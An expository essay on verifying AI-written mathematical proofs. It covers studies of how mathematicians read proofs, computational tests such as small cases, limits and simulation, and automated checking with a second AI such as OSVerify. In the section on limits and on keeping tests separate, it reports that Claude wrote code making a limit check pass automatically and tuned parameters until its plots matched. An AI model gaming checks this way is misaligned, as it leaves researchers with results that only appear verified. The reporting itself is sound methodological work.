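The effort needed to repair a flawed proof varies widely. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix all the problems in ProofCouncil's June answer on von Neumann algebras. Long calculations can close the gap in the answers to Abouzaid's question, but they would become extremely burdensome in any generalisation. ProofCouncil's matroid proof depends on a "fact" that is not in the literature. The referees think it is probably true, but they spent a long time looking for a proof and found only some ideas. Filling the gap in GPT-5.5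 Pro's answer to the weighted-voting problem may be harder than solving the original problem, because even a slightly weakened version of one of the answer's lemmas would yield an open conjecture.

Models can often make the easier repairs themselves. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts confirmed 26 errors in proofs by Claude Opus. The model then tried each proof again with a summary of the error to avoid, and this resolved all 26. But these propositions already had human proofs, so a correct argument was known to exist, which may not be true of a new lemma.

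Some arguments are beyond repair because they would prove something false. Nikhil Srivastava's February question concerned an inequality for polynomials with only real roots. The inequality fails for polynomials in general, but GPT-5.2 Pro's attempt never used the real roots, so if its steps had worked, they would also have proved the false general version. A reader can check for this without finding the faulty line, by marking where the proof uses each hypothesis and seeing whether any goes unused. Weinberger applied similar reasoning to the answers that relied on the false fixed-point lemma. Those answers used only two general properties of the space, and no argument from those two alone can work, because a known example has both properties and a group of the kind the answers supposedly ruled out.

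## What human readers catch and miss

Experts found most of the errors described so far by reading the proofs. Researchers in mathematics education studied this kind of reading well before language models existed by giving mathematicians short arguments and recording how they reached a verdict.

### How readers settle a doubtful step

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged arguments from number theory. All eight were active researchers, but none worked in number theory. They first read four short arguments, presented as student work, for the claim that n is divisible by 3 whenever n² is. They then had 45 minutes to read up to four longer arguments, presented as submissions to an expository journal.

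Together, the readers came to 225 statements that they could reasonably have judged. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They accepted the other 77 after being unsure at first. The reader worked out a proof of the step in only 15 cases, accepted an informal reason in 33 and relied on examples alone in 19.

How much a check by example shows depends on whether the examples cover every case. One reader checked the statement that a number with remainder 3 on division by 4 is never a perfect square. The reader squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, found remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and also tried 24. This check amounts to a proof, because the remainder of a square depends only on the remainder of the original number, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 cover all four possibilities. For the statement that 3^a + 1 has remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, the reader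 checked only 3² + 1 = 10. The statement is true because 9 and all its powers have remainder 1 on division by 8, but the single case doesn't show that.

Weber could not tell whether such readers saw how to turn their examples into a proof or settled for being fairly sure. Anyone reading an AI-written proof can at least mark the steps they accepted from examples, because those steps still need checking.

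### Asking what licenses each line

Weber wrote one of the longer arguments as a trap. It is a supposed proof that infinitely many primes have remainder 1 on division by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. If there were only finitely many, their product plus 4 would also have remainder 1, and none of them would divide it. The argument then relies on the claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, which would give a contradiction.

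The theorem is true, but that last statement is false. If 5 were the only prime on the list, the result would be 9, whose only prime factor is 3. If the list were 5 and 13, the result would be 69, whose prime factors, 3 and 23, both have remainder 3. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) reused the trap and the four short arguments, and added a new argument from calculus. Its readers were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. Cameras hidden in the screen tracked their eyes as they read. The table shows how many readers accepted each argument in the two studies.

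| Argument | Mathematicians, 2008 | Mathematicians, 2012 | Undergraduates, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with muddled cases and wrong algebra | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Divisibility by 3, assuming the conclusion | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Infinitely many primes, with a false step | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Divisibility by 3, sound but awkwardly written | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
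| Divisibility by 3, with a reason left out | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| The integral of 1/x | not used | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

Three of the arguments contain a clear error. The mathematicians gave 60 verdicts on these three and made no false acceptances (a false acceptance is a wrong proof that a check lets through). The undergraduates accepted them about half the time. But the arguments are at most nine lines long, so this result is weak evidence that mathematicians would catch an error on the sixth page of a research proof.

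The undergraduates and the mathematicians took about equally long, but the undergraduates spent 55 percent of their time on formulae and the mathematicians 45 percent. Both groups spent the rest on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the undergraduates. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

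Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons that a line follows from earlier ones. To test this, they counted how often readers of the trap looked from a line back to the previous one and then forward again. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a line needed a warrant than where it didn't, and the undergraduates 5.0 more times. The test is weaker than it looks because six of the eight transitions between lines needed a warrant. If the counts are totals, a group that rereads more everywhere would also show a larger difference.

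The short argument with a missing reason goes straight from n × n = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n. The warrant for this step is that 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The same step fails for 4, which is not prime, because 4 divides 6 × 6 but not 6. A reader who writes "because 3 is prime" next to the line has found the condition it depends on. When an AI-written proof uses a phrase such as "by a standard argument", the reader has to find the missing warrant in the same way.

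Before checking individual lines, seven of Weber's eight mathematicians also checked how the argument was organised, such as whether it was a proof by contradiction and what it assumed. This quickly exposes an argument that assumes its own conclusion. Mathematicians' descriptions of how they read are not always accurate. Several of Weber's said they first read through a proof for the big picture, but those in the 2012 study spent, on average, half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One of them said she would normally scan a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she had not. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* also found no evidence of skimming when mathematicians read whole research papers.

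Readers of a long AI-written proof will therefore probably do best to get an overview as a separate task, before checking any line. They can write down what the proof assumes and what each part has to establish.

### Disagreement about what a proof may leave out

All eight mathematicians in Weber's study noticed the missing reason about primes and knew how to supply it. Five rejected the argument anyway because they thought a student should not assume a theorem that makes the exercise trivial. Another said he would call the proof fine if it came from Weber, but was unsure about accepting it from a student.

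The calculus argument starts from a formula that holds for every k except −1:

∫x^k dx = (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1) + c.

As k approaches −1, the fraction approaches ln x. For x = 2 and k = −0.99 it is 0.6956, and ln 2 is 0.6931. The conclusion that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c is correct, but the argument includes no justification for assuming that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. This is easy to justify, because x^k approaches 1/x uniformly between 1 and any other positive number. One of the mathematicians objected instead that the argument doesn't include a definition of the logarithm, which is commonly defined by this very integral.

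In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians to evaluate an argument for this formula. Hanna and Larvor report in *As Thurston Says?* that 29 accepted it and 80 rejected it, for three different reasons. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident, but those who accepted it usually did not change their minds after seeing an objection other mathematicians had raised.

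Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Hanna and Larvor are more cautious. Nobody knows how carefully the 109 mathematicians read the proof, and people tend to be lenient with arguments for conclusions they already believe. Some of the 29 who called the proof valid may also have meant only that they could write a valid proof by using it as instructions.

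A later survey found much more agreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that over 98 percent agreed on each of three arguments, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument from empirical evidence. The mathematicians disagreed about a computer-assisted proof, which 62 percent accepted, and a proof that was only a picture, which 39 percent accepted.

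Mathematicians mostly agree about ordinary proofs with the steps written out, and disagree about unusual methods and about how much a proof may omit. AI-written proofs usually look ordinary, but the June referees found that these proofs often omit the hardest step. If two people check such a proof and both call it valid, one may have filled a gap that the other never noticed. It helps if each checker lists the steps they had to fill in and how they justified them.

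### Trust in the author

Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. "There is something about trusting the source," one explained. If a step looked odd, four would tend to assume that a student had made a mistake, but would try to make sense of the same step if a mathematician had written it. One mathematician usually skips the proofs in published papers if he is convinced that the result is true.

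A proof's source can also change what people think of its quality. Hanna and Larvor describe an experiment in which half of the participants learned that a proof came from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of especially elegant proofs. Pure mathematicians who knew this rated its beauty higher than those who didn't. Loughborough University's *When a proof feels beautiful even if you don't completely understand it* (2026) warns that a pleasing or impressive proof may make readers feel they understand it, whether or not they do.

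Readers can misjudge an AI-written proof by treating it as either a student's work or a colleague's. A reader who treats it as student work may reject a sound but unfamiliar argument, as Sun and colleagues did with the copula proof. A reader who treats it as a colleague's work will assume that each odd step has a reason, which is less safe to assume with a model than with a colleague. Finding the reason and writing it down improves the proof, but a reader who only assumes there is one may accept an unjustified step.

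These studies all used human-written arguments, so applying their findings to AI-written text involves some guesswork. Newer research often concerns automated checking instead. *QEDBench* (2026), for example, examines how reliably language models judge university-level proofs.

### Conitzer's open problem

In *Even more on AI and math* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes receiving an AI-written proof of a result he cared about. In 2015 he posed two open problems at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, after working on them himself. He gave them to various people over the years, but nobody sent him a solution. When he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, it made only partial progress.

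His colleague Ryan O'Donnell then gave the same model the first problem and suggested that it start by trying to prove NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. O'Donnell thought the model was probably better at proofs of this kind. It ran for nearly an hour and returned a solution on the first attempt.

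The proof was more than seven pages long. Conitzer found it well written on the surface, but it gave little intuition and introduced so much notation that he could not keep it all in his head, even in his own research area. To him, it read as if the author had kept going where most people would have stopped to look for something simpler. He and O'Donnell both asked the AI to find faults in the proof, including by checking many examples. It found none, which was the main reason Conitzer suspected the proof was correct.

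He decided that proving the result himself would be easier than understanding the AI's proof. His version takes two pages and proves something slightly stronger. He also wrote a one-page sketch that is nearly complete. Knowing which way the answer would go helped, and he thinks he may have picked up some intuition from the AI's seven pages. His proof also resembles others he had written on related questions. Writing it still took long enough to put him behind on other work.

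ChatGPT 5.5 Pro then reviewed the new proof for both men. Conitzer's copy of the model complimented him more readily, while O'Donnell's gave little praise and was quicker to point out where the text should be more precise. Both copies eventually accepted the proof, and Conitzer says the comments improved it.

The new theorem is stronger and so implies the old one, which confirms the AI's answer. The AI's seven-page proof could still contain a wrong step. This no longer matters to anyone who only wants to use the theorem, but someone who wants to reuse a technique from the longer proof would still have to check it.

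### May anyone rely on a proof that nobody understands?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), object to such proofs whether or not anyone finds an error in them. They argue that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem beyond someone's word for it. In principle, anyone can check a proof alone, but only if people can understand it and share it with one another. A proof that people can neither understand nor share can't justify belief in the way that proofs traditionally have, even if its conclusion is true.

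A person could in principle read all 17.4 million lines of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, it would take more than 16 years. Some human proofs are also too long for a single reader. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure, combines results that fill thousands of pages. Mathematicians broadly accept it, though some who worked on it expect it to contain many errors, which they believe experts could fix. De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own fields. However, people wrote the parts of the classification and could explain them, whereas nobody can yet explain why Claude's proof works.

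Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, go further and argue that human checking can't give an AI-written proof proper mathematical justification. They begin by observing that reliability alone doesn't make something a proof. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime in repeated rounds, each using a randomly chosen number. A number that isn't prime has less than one chance in a trillion of passing 20 rounds, so a pass is probably more reliable than many long proofs, but mathematicians don't count it as a proof. One explanation, from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, is that a proof must convince an expert through its steps alone, while the test also requires the expert to trust that the numbers were chosen at random.

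Tanswell and Berg then argue that a model's good record can never guarantee its next answer, because a model learns from finitely many examples and more than one rule fits any finite set. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined an operation, "quus", that gives the same results as addition until the total passes some enormous number. No test below that number could show whether a model had learned addition or quus. So however reliable a model becomes, trust in its unread output resembles trust in the primality test. They acknowledge the objection that people also learn addition from finitely many examples.

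This worry matters much less once somebody reads the proof. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model that gets 2 + 2 right everywhere except on line 1389, where it writes 5. A reader who reaches that line can see the mistake without knowing what rule the model learned. The case against human checking therefore depends on their other claim, that AI-written proofs are harder to check than human ones, partly because the AI's prose is convincing. They compare the checker to a "reverse centaur", a person who works as the machine's assistant, and conclude that such checking can't supply a missing justification.

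Conitzer's experience supports the claim that checking is hard, but a hard check can still succeed. By Easwaran's standard, an expert who has checked every step and found it convincing has the same reason to believe the theorem whoever wrote the proof. Dobriban reached that point after weeks of work, but someone who has only read an AI-written proof quickly, trusting it as they would a colleague's, has not reached it.

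The main reply to both papers is that truth and insight are separately valuable. Conitzer says a proof has two purposes, to make sure a statement is correct and to explain why. Before computers, a proof usually served both, because the best way to make sure of a result was to understand it. Now a proof often serves only one. For example, a computer search has established that a sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. Tanswell and Berg point out that nothing in the search explains why the number is 17, but they also think hardly anyone still considers it worth looking for an error. Insight can also come without a complete proof, as it did in Dobriban's work with GPT-5 Pro.

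If knowing that a lemma is true and understanding why are separate goods, a researcher who needs only the first can rely on a proof that nobody understands, as long as something else shows that it is correct. A proof assistant can do this for a formal proof. Conitzer received seven pages of ordinary prose, and he describes such proofs as being in "a bit of a strange space between the purposes". No proof assistant had checked the steps, and the reader best placed to understand them had given up. The only remaining support was that the AI had found no fault, which is some evidence that the theorem is true but doesn't explain why.

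Mathematics as a whole still needs insight, even if we accept the reply. All eight of Weber's mathematicians said they wanted more from a proof than knowing it was valid, and three said they often cared more about the ideas than about validity. Past insight also makes people better at finding errors. One of the eight, an analyst, said that in his own field he had "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and could sense whether an argument would work, while in number theory he had to check every step. Conitzer doubts that he could have found his two-page proof without having spent time proving related results when he was younger. He wonders whether he would have done that work if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour for the answer.

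## Tests by computation: small cases, limits and simulation

A researcher who can't follow a proof can still test its conclusion, as Conitzer did when he had the AI check many examples. A single counterexample refutes the conclusion and is often easy to confirm. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has an inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Shurui Liu reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, found a map in three variables that has such a determinant but no inverse. Anyone can confirm this by computing the determinant and checking that two different points have the same image. Passing a test is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on what the test covers.

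### Small cases

Some false claims hold in every small case. For two coupons that turn up with probabilities x and y on each draw, the expected number of draws needed to collect both is

1/x + 1/y − 1/(x + y).

With more coupons, the formula adds a term for each single coupon, subtracts one for each pair, adds one for each triple, and so on. The result is always positive because it is a waiting time. In 2017, Suvrit Sra conjectured that it stays positive when the probabilities are replaced by positive definite matrices, the matrix counterpart of positive numbers. Numerical tests with four matrices supported the conjecture. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) proves it for up to five matrices of any size, so no test with four or five matrices could have refuted it. The paper also gives a counterexample with six 3 × 3 matrices, found by GPT Pro.

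A finite check can still prove a general claim if its cases cover every possibility, as they did when one of Weber's readers squared 5, 6, 7 and 8. Checking four values of n is also enough to prove that the first n squares add up to n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, if we already know that the sum is a polynomial of degree 3 in n. Two such polynomials that agree at four values are identical.

Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, describe a much larger check of this kind. Their agents proved that for nine positive numbers in a circle, the sum of

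(x_i − x_(i+1)) / (x_(i+1) + x_(i+2))

is never negative. Rotating the circle puts the largest number first and leaves 40,320 possible orders for the other eight. For each order, a program rewrote the claim in terms of the gaps between the numbers. In a simpler example, if x = y + t, then x³ + 2y³ − 3xy² becomes 3yt² + t³, which can't be negative when y and t are positive. In 36,815 of the orders, every coefficient was positive in the same way, and the program used other certificates for the rest.

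Checking only some of the orders would have proved much less. After 1,152 orders, the agents noticed a pattern that might have shortened the work, but the general rule it suggested was false. The standard methods also failed on order number 5,916. An agent whose only job was to look for counterexamples found none for that order. Cao and colleagues did not treat this as a proof, so the system had to construct a separate certificate.

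### Searching where a claim might fail

Random examples are often the easiest tests for a false claim to pass. *Quasi-linear Time Multiplication of Sparse Polynomials with Integer Coefficients* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) refuted a published lemma about multiplying two polynomials with few terms but very large exponents. The algorithm in the lemma picks a random prime p and replaces each exponent with its remainder on division by p. According to the lemma, the product of the two reduced polynomials has no more terms than the original product, with probability at least 3/4.

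Suppose each polynomial has five terms. If no terms merge or cancel when we multiply them, the product has 25 terms, and the reduced product can't have more. Typical random polynomials therefore pass. The counterexample uses

(1 − X^N)⁴ and (1 + X^N)⁴, with N = 10^20.

Their product, (1 − X^(2N))⁴, has only five terms because so many cancel. After the reduction, some terms that should cancel have exponents that differ by p, so they remain. The algorithm could choose any of 30,182 primes for this input, and only 7,495 of them (about 25 percent) keep the number of terms at five.

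This refutes the lemma but not the theorem that relied on it. Huang and colleagues note that a different analysis might still show that the algorithm works, and they proved the theorem using another algorithm. A researcher who asks an agent for counterexamples should therefore also request structured inputs, such as ones with heavy cancellation, repeated values or extreme sizes.

The search also has to be precise enough to detect small violations. One inequality in Sra's collection compares different measures of a matrix's size and depends on an exponent s. It holds for every whole number s, so testing only those would never refute it. For s = 6/5, a 21 × 21 matrix gives 1.0000006 for a ratio that would be at most 1 if the inequality held. A test with a tolerance of one in a hundred thousand would have missed this violation. To rule out rounding error, Sra used interval arithmetic to calculate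 guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the ratio, and both were above 1.

Counterexamples can also reveal that a formal statement doesn't match the intended one. According to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, AI agents in a project on statistical learning theory repeatedly checked three wrongly formalized statements without noticing the mistakes. A person found them by constructing counterexamples.

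### Special cases, limits and algebra

A general theorem often contains a simpler case that one can work out exactly. A 2026 preprint by McSwiggen and Sahi stated a theorem about Macdonald polynomials, which depend on two parameters, q and t. When both equal r, they become the much simpler Schur polynomials, and the theorem would require that

3/(1 + r + r²) ≥ 1/r

for every r between 0 and 1. At r = 1/2, the left side is 12/7 and the right side is 2. Sra credits GPT-5.6 Pro with this counterexample. The inequality in fact fails throughout the range, because 1 + r + r² exceeds 3r by (1 − r)². At r = 1, just outside the range, both sides equal 1, so that convenient value would have hidden the error.

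Letting one quantity grow while the others stay fixed can expose a careless simplification. Computer scientists often ignore logarithmic factors and shorten a running time of n log n to roughly n. By analogy, one of Cao and colleagues' agents wrongly shortened m log n to roughly m, and a human mathematician noticed the mistake. If m is fixed at 1, m log n still grows without limit as n grows.

Limits are less useful for choosing between two plausible formulas. In one dimension with r = 2, Dobriban's contamination rate is ε^(2s/(s+3/2)), while balancing the cruder estimate from 2023 in the same way gives ε^(2s/(s+2)). Both approach ε² as the smoothness s grows, so this limit can't show which is right.

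A wrong formula may pass a limit test automatically. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes a particle physics calculation done with Claude Opus 4.5. The full result had to agree with a simpler one when a correction factor equalled 1. Claude's code multiplied the simpler result by that factor instead of carrying out the required calculation, so the two agreed at 1 anyway. Claude also did not know which checks to run. When Schwartz named the standard ones for the field, each exposed errors in the equations or the code.

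A case where an inequality becomes an equality tests several lines of its proof at once. The nine-number sum above is 0 when all nine numbers are equal. Suppose a proof has three steps: the sum is at least A, A is at least B, and B is at least 0. If the steps are correct, A and B must also be 0 when the numbers are equal. If B is 0.1 there, at least one of the first two steps is false. If A and B are both 0, the proof may still fail for other numbers.

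A computer algebra system can test a single identity by subtracting one side from the other and simplifying. A result of 0 is usually more reliable than a check by eye. But the identity may still fail for exceptional values, such as k = −1 in the integral of x^k. The test also doesn't show whether the proof needs that identity or a slightly different one.

### Simulating a variance

A simulation generates data from a model many times to estimate a quantity that a formula is supposed to give. For example, the sample variance s² of n observations is the sum of their squared distances from the sample mean, divided by n − 1. For normal data with variance σ², the variance of s² is 2σ⁴/(n − 1). Suppose an AI gives 2σ⁴/n instead. With σ = 1 and n = 20, the correct value is 0.1053, which is 5.3 percent higher than the AI's value of 0.1000.

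To test the AI's formula, a program draws 20 normal numbers, calculates s², repeats this R times and takes the variance of the R results. The relative standard error of this simulated variance is about √(2.63/R), where 2.63 is 2 + 12/(n − 1) with n = 20.

| Sample size n | Runs R | Difference between formulas | Relative standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 1 |
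| 20 | 10,000 | 5.3% | 1.6% | 3 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

With 1,000 runs, the simulation can't reliably distinguish the formulas, so it could be reported as "agreeing with theory" whichever formula was being tested. With 100,000 runs, it clearly rules out the wrong one. At n = 2,000, separating them by three standard errors would take more than 70 million runs of 2,000 numbers each.

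The formulas differ most in small samples. At n = 2, the AI's formula gives 1 and the other gives 2. A simulation of 1,000 runs separates these values by about four standard errors, but the variance can also be calculated exactly. With two observations, s² is half the square of their difference, which has the same distribution as the square of one standard normal variable. That distribution has variance 2, so the AI's formula is wrong. If the AI had offered 2σ⁴/n only as an approximation for large n, it would be correct despite failing at n = 2.

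The same method could test an assumption inside a longer proof. In the genetics problem that Sun and colleagues set, GPT-5.4 assumed the variance of the estimated LD scores. Simulating data from the original model would have given a variance to compare with the assumed one.

### Rates and unspecified constants

Many theorems in statistics give only the rate at which an error shrinks. If the error is C/n^a, then

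log(error) = log C − a log n,

so a plot of log(error) against log n is a straight line with slope −a. To test a claimed rate, a researcher simulates the error at several widely spaced sample sizes and measures the slope.

Qin and Xu (2026), in *StatsClaw*, did this for three ways of fitting a probit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. They simulated 500 datasets at each sample size, from 200 to 5,000, and the error shrank like 1/√n, as theory predicts. The largest sample is 25 times the smallest, so an error proportional to 1/√n should fall by a factor of 5, while one proportional to n^(−0.4) would fall by a factor of only 3.6. With 500 datasets, each measured error is accurate to about 3 percent, which is easily precise enough to distinguish the two rates.

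Logarithmic factors are harder to detect. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, √(log n / n) falls by a factor of 7.1 and n^(−0.4) by a factor of 6.3, so the first could be mistaken for a slightly different power of n. Terms that become negligible in large samples can also distort the slope. If the error is 1/√n + 5/n, the slope is −0.61 between 100 and 1,000 but −0.51 between 10,000 and 100,000. Measuring the slope separately over the largest samples helps show whether it is still changing.

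A bound such as "the error is at most C/√n for some constant C" is almost impossible to refute by simulation, because a large enough C will fit any finite set of simulated errors. On a log-log plot of error against n, a slope flatter than −1/2 is a warning, but it contradicts the bound only if it stays that flat as n grows.

One of Sra's examples shows how misleading this can be. Take n lists of n numbers, all between −1 and 1, and choose a plus or minus sign for each list before adding the lists together. The claim was that some choice of signs keeps the size of every total below C√S, where S is the largest sum of squares at any position and C is the same for every n. (The original conjecture was about matrices, and this is a special case.) In a family of examples found by GPT-5.5 Pro, with n = 2^m, the smallest C that works is

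(m − 1)/√(m + 1).

The formula gives 2.7 for about a thousand lists and 4.1 for about a million. A simulation of this family with up to a million lists would suggest that C = 5 is enough, and C = 10 would not fail until n reached about 10^31. The claim is false because the formula grows without limit, which no finite set of simulations could show.

A researcher can make such a bound testable by asking the agent to work out C explicitly. A single example above the bound would then refute it.

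### Keeping the test separate from the derivation

The wrong formula 2σ⁴/n is the correct variance of a different quantity, the average squared distance from the true mean. An agent could arrive at it by treating the sample mean as the true mean. If the same agent writes the simulation, it may also measure distances from the true mean there. The simulation would then give about 0.100 at n = 20 and appear to confirm the formula.

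StatsClaw, a set of instructions for Claude Code, is meant to prevent this kind of shared mistake when Claude writes statistical software. A planning agent reads the source material and writes a separate specification for each of three other agents.

| Agent | What it receives | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The steps of the algorithm | The true parameter values and the tests |
| Simulator | How to generate the data | How the algorithm works |
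| Tester | The expected behaviour and tolerances | The code and how the simulator generates data |

Because the builder doesn't have the true parameter values, it can't write code that just returns them. The simulator can't choose data that suits the algorithm, and the tester can't copy the code's logic into the tests. In the probit project, the tester compared one method with a trusted R function, and the results agreed to within 10^(−8).

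Separating the agents did not catch every bug. When StatsClaw translated a package from R to Python, the new code passed all 34 tests but still contained six bugs. One made the code return a different kind of standard error from the one requested, without warning. A reviewing agent that could see all the specifications and outputs found the bugs after the user asked for an audit. StatsClaw had also produced the 34 tests, so the example supports the audit more than it supports separation, although Qin and Xu consider it their strongest evidence for separation. They did not compare the result with an ordinary session. All the agents also depend on the planner. If it misreads a formula, the mistake goes into all three specifications, so the planner first summarizes its understanding for the user to check.

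To apply the same idea to a proof, a researcher can open a new session and supply only the definitions and the model, without the derivation or the claimed answer. The agent writes the simulation and reports an estimate, which the researcher then compares with the formula. Withholding the answer also prevents the agent from adjusting the simulation to match it. Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted parameters until its plots matched, instead of looking for the errors. In *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician*, Lipshitz suggests a less strict workflow, where the researcher shows Claude the relevant part of the paper and discusses how to test it before Claude writes the code.

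A test may fail because of a problem in the test code rather than in the theorem. Python's NumPy library divides by n by default when it calculates a variance, while R divides by n − 1. With NumPy's default, the simulation at n = 20 would give about 0.095, which matches neither formula. The researcher therefore has to check the definitions in the test code before rejecting the theorem.

### Testing the argument itself

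Dropping a hypothesis tests the proof as well as its conclusion. The formula 2σ⁴/(n − 1) requires normal data. If each observation is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the variance of s² is 2/(n(n − 1)), which at n = 20 is a twentieth of what the formula gives. A correct proof must therefore fail at some step without normality, and that step should use a property specific to the normal distribution, such as its fourth moment, 3σ⁴. If every step still seems to hold, one of them must be wrong, as in the attempt at Srivastava's inequality that never used the real roots. A wrong proof may also pass this test, since a derivation of 2σ⁴/n that confuses the sample mean with the population mean may use the fourth moment too, and so fail at the expected step.

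A counterexample can help find the faulty step in a proof. Bui-Thanh found the false step behind the AI's theorem about mirrored coefficients by going through the proof carefully. Substituting the coefficients 1 and 0 from the integration by parts into each line would have narrowed the search, because the first line that is false for them must come from a faulty step.

Another test is to run the same argument on a nearby claim that is known to be false. Sra's proof for up to five matrices compares the terms for pairs with the terms for single matrices. Each pair's term is at most a quarter of the sum of its two single terms, and each matrix belongs to n − 1 pairs, so the pair terms together are at most (n − 1)/4 times the single terms. For five matrices this factor is 1, so subtracting the pair terms can't make the total negative. For six it is 5/4, and the argument stops working exactly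 where the conjecture becomes false. A supposed proof that also worked for six matrices would have to contain an error. However, an argument can fail even where the claim is true. If the matrices are replaced by positive numbers, the sum is positive however many there are, but this argument still fails at six.

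## Asking a second AI to check

Computation can refute a formula or a claim, but it doesn't check the reasoning that connects them. The cheapest way to check that reasoning is to have another AI session read it. The reliability of its verdict depends on what the session has already seen, which model it uses and what the researcher asks it to do.

### The author as judge

An and colleagues observed that a model tends to accept its own proof when its earlier reasoning is still in its context. Suppose the model assumed early on that a function is continuous, although the problem doesn't say so. If the researcher later asks it to check a step that needs continuity, the step looks fine because the assumption is already in the context.

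A fresh session that receives only the problem and the finished proof doesn't have those notes, but it still runs the same model. If the model has learned that a theorem holds at every point when it holds only at almost every point, it will probably make the same mistake when checking the proof. An and colleagues first used separate calls to one model to write and verify proofs, and found that the verifier often missed subtle flaws.

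Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, used the same arrangement. One copy of GPT-5 wrote proofs, and another, which differed only in its instructions, either accepted them or reported where they failed. According to the abstract, almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory were solved. But in a notice at the top, from November 2025, Le Duc and Liberti asked readers not to take any of the proofs as correct for now, because they were still working out which ones were right, which the second copy's approval had not established.

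A model from another company probably has different blind spots. The two models may still share some, since the companies train them on much of the same mathematical literature.

### How OSVerify works

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding an error is harder than confirming one that someone has pointed out. A model asked whether a proof is correct has to do both at once. The paper's system, OSVerify, separates them.

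A model first splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is too short. Counting the whole proof, this gives up to seven pieces.

For each piece of the proof, a proposer receives the problem, the full proof and the piece to concentrate on. It lists suspected errors, and for each one it quotes the passage, explains what is wrong and traces the effect on the conclusion. Reading the whole proof can expose a flawed strategy, while concentrating on a short piece is better for finding a wrong step. The proposer is meant to miss as few errors as possible, so it also raises false alarms.

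A validator then judges one suspected error at a time, with the full proof in view, and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". OSVerify repeats this 16 times for each suspected error and counts the "substantial" votes. The proof's score is the highest count that any suspected error receives, because one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof. If three suspected errors get 0, 3 and 14 votes, the score is 14. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

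An error can be hard to find but easy to confirm, as a solution in one of the test sets shows. The problem concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. According to the solution, every cut must then run all the way across, so the pieces are parallel strips. A square cut into a top half and two bottom quarters is a counterexample. The cut between the quarters stops at the centre of the square, which is a corner of both quarters but lies in the middle of the top half's lower side. No three pieces share a corner, yet the pieces are not parallel strips. A quick drawing is enough to confirm this, but expert annotators had marked the solution as correct. Nie and colleagues relabelled five of the 42 solutions that the annotators had accepted in this set.

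They also measured the difference on solutions to First Proof problems, giving the model gpt-oss-120b either a whole proof or a single suspected error. The chance that it scored a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for suspected errors (guessing would give 0.5). GPT-6 Astra had decided which suspected errors were real, so the 0.90 partly measures agreement between the two models.

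### Results on known proofs

The true negative rate is the share of wrong proofs that a verifier rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. Any verifier can raise its true negative rate by rejecting more proofs, including correct ones, so Nie and colleagues compared methods at a false negative rate of at most 5 percent. One competing method used a model's single verdict on the whole proof, and another collected 16 verdicts and counted the votes.

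Of the three test sets, Putnam100 contains solutions to problems from an undergraduate competition, Hard2Verify contains AI-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains human and AI solutions to the 20 First Proof problems from February and June. The table gives the true negative rates.

| Test set (wrong, correct) | Model | One verdict | 16 votes | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
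| Putnam100 (58, 50) | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% |
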